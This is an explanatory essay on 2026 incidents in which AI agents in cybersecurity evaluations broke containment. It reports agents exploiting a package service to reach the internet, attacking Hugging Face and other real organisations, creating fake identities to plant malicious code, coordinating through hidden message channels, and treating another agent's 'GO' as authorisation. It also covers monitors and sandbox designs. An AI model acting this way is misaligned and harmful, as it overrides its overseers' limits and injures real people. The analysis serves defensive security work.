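The models in SandboxEscapeBench were told to break out, but in July 2026 AISI found agents taking actions nobody had asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve challenges in a simulated network. AISI tested seven models with open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity.

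In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created several fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

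AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. No agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems as intended, but gave almost no protection to other people on the internet. AISI had wrongly assumed that agents would use the internet only to get tools for the exercise. It had accepted the risk of other uses with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

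A filter for hostile text would not have prevented this, because the agents were pursuing the task AISI had given them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within its intended scope. An agent also went beyond that scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI is now restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

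### A permitted service that reached too far

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security flaws. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and some private data.

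The agents' containers could not contact the internet directly. But some tasks required installing software, so OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal service that could download packages from the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make this service send requests for them. Like Hardy's compiler, the service became a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to contact destinations the agents had chosen. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that have their own connections.

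The agents also exchanged messages through the package service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. This made the service what Lampson called a storage channel. According to METR, an independent research institute, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

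Some messages changed what other agents did. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and carried on. This is very similar to a prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent. An input limit could have helped, but OpenAI had not expected the agents to have any messages to read.

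Very difficult tasks contributed to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many agents looked for solutions elsewhere instead of giving up.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the package service broke down under the agents' activity. The leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the messages were. Staff blocked the weakness they had identified and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

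OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and has widened its monitoring of the reasoning that models write while they work. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so this does not show how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack.

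OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to independently review only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore does not assess how the company handled the warnings in May.

### A boundary that nobody had checked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. The runs used an environment from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but there was, so the agents did not have to break out of the environment. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic and Irregular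 had each assumed that the environment was closed, and neither had verified it carefully enough.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data and did not stop when it recognised that the company was real.
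- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had considered that this might be the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled cases. The incidents do show that a sentence in a prompt provides little protection. Telling the models that they had no internet access did not limit their actions, and probably encouraged them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A working block on outside connections would have protected the three organisations whatever the models believed.

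### Channels that the controls missed

OpenAI had another incident less than a month after it published its plans for stricter network controls. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet connections and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Complete mediation, one of the seven assumptions in Dongol's list, failed because the agent had a way to communicate that the filter did not control.

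Ordinary files can also provide a channel out of the sandbox. Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that trusted software outside the sandbox had acted on files that coding agents had written, much as a server might run a backup script written by an agent.

### Poor engineering or unreliable boundaries?

One explanation for the incidents is that the sandboxes were badly built. Anthropic considers its own case "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). If so, operators should take familiar precautions: checking that connections meant to be closed are closed, installing security updates, and giving each service only the access it needs. The easier scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench support this explanation, because their weaknesses are mistakes that a careful administrator could avoid.

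The other explanation is that a capable and persistent agent will eventually find a flaw in any boundary that offers many functions. OpenAI's July incident fits this explanation better, because the company had tested its sandbox, the flaws were previously unknown, and rebuilding the package service kept the agents out for only a few days. OpenAI now advises organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust. SandboxEscapeBench also suggests that a boundary that holds against one generation of models can quickly fail against the next.

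Which explanation is right affects how useful an agent can be. If careful engineering is enough, an agent can keep a package service, a browser and other complicated tools. Otherwise, designers have to remove functions or expect some layers to fail. For example, OpenAI could have given its agents a fixed, read-only collection of packages on a machine with no internet connection. The agents would have had much less to exploit, but they could not have installed anything outside the collection.

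None of these incidents involved a very narrow boundary, such as a virtual machine with no network connection and no shared services. They are good evidence against trusting complicated sandboxes, but they don't show that agents can break out of every sandbox.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%), and broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed (about 0.004%). These percentages are not comparable, because Anthropic counted only break-ins and did not say how many of its runs had an open internet connection, whereas AISI had deliberately opened the connection.

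Companies also have little reason to report that a sandbox worked as intended, so published incidents are a biased sample. On the other hand, some failures may go unnoticed. Two of the three operators took months to recognise what their agents had done:

| Operator | Activity began | Operator recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
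| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General monitoring of network traffic |

Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the break-ins on its own. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these cases might have remained unknown for much longer.

The evaluations also differed greatly from ordinary use because they tested how well models can attack computer systems, and the operators had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In a test after the July incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

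### Sandboxes in ordinary products

Marchand and colleagues write that large companies hosting AI models typically isolate agents with small virtual machines or with software that sits between a program and the host's kernel. Many open-source agents and tools on developers' own computers use ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and compatible with existing software. This weaker isolation is therefore common on machines that hold people's own files and passwords.

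A sandbox can also be more convenient than constantly supervising a coding agent, because commands that stay within set limits on files and network access can run without the user's approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent, Claude Code, had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Fewer prompts may improve security too, since people are less likely to approve them without reading. But the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and a sandbox with overly generous limits would also reduce prompts.

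OpenAI offers another way to reduce supervision of its coding agent, Codex. In auto-review mode, a second model examines tool calls that need additional permissions before they run, and can block a call or ask the user to decide. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, though it calls these results preliminary. The agents in the records were not working under the reviewer, so they had no reason to try to deceive it. This makes the test easier than an attack by an agent that knows about the reviewer.

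Personal assistants that people run on their own computers are often less well protected. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. They chose the most popular GitHub project from each of four groups: general-purpose agents, agents designed for security, minimal agents, and programs that wrap an existing agent in a protective environment. They compare the model to an untrusted computer user, and the software around it to the kernel, which should enforce the rules whatever the user does.

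| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Network filtering | None | Partial | None | Full |
| Separate contexts for different tools | None | None | None | None |

"Partial" can mean that a protection covers only some attacks or that the user has to configure it. IronClaw, for instance, runs tools in a sandbox that can access only the agent's workspace and a list of approved web addresses. The sandbox does not provide complete mediation, because it covers only tools that the agent calls directly, not those it reaches through a separate tool server. NemoClaw avoids most such gaps by putting the whole agent in a sandbox, but someone can still add arbitrary tools to it or replace a trusted tool with a malicious one.

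In all four agents, the output of one tool can also influence the next call, which a sandbox does not prevent.

By May 2026, OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub and had more than 100 publicly catalogued security flaws, five of them critical. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections in the four agents failed in practice, and that using the agents securely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Many people who install a personal assistant probably lack that knowledge. The study excludes coding agents, whose developers control the environment more tightly, so its findings do not cover products such as Claude Code or Codex.

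It is harder to find out how companies protect the agents they build into their own products. In 2025, von Hippel and Miyazono noted that the tool-use features of popular model providers included no isolation by default, and that the documentation did not suggest adding any. They surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. All five used programming software with AI features, four had people review code, and four raised security concerns. None let AI change software customers were using without human approval. But a founder outside the survey described a system in which a model fixed errors and its changes went live automatically after passing a single test.

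Von Hippel and Miyazono also obtained traffic figures from Maitai, a company that hosts language models and routes requests to them. Its customers used tool calls in 32.7% of their requests and structured outputs in 21.2%. These figures suggest that tool use was already common among Maitai's customers in early 2025, but they do not include how many of those tools ran in a sandbox. The survey of founders also had no questions about sandboxes.
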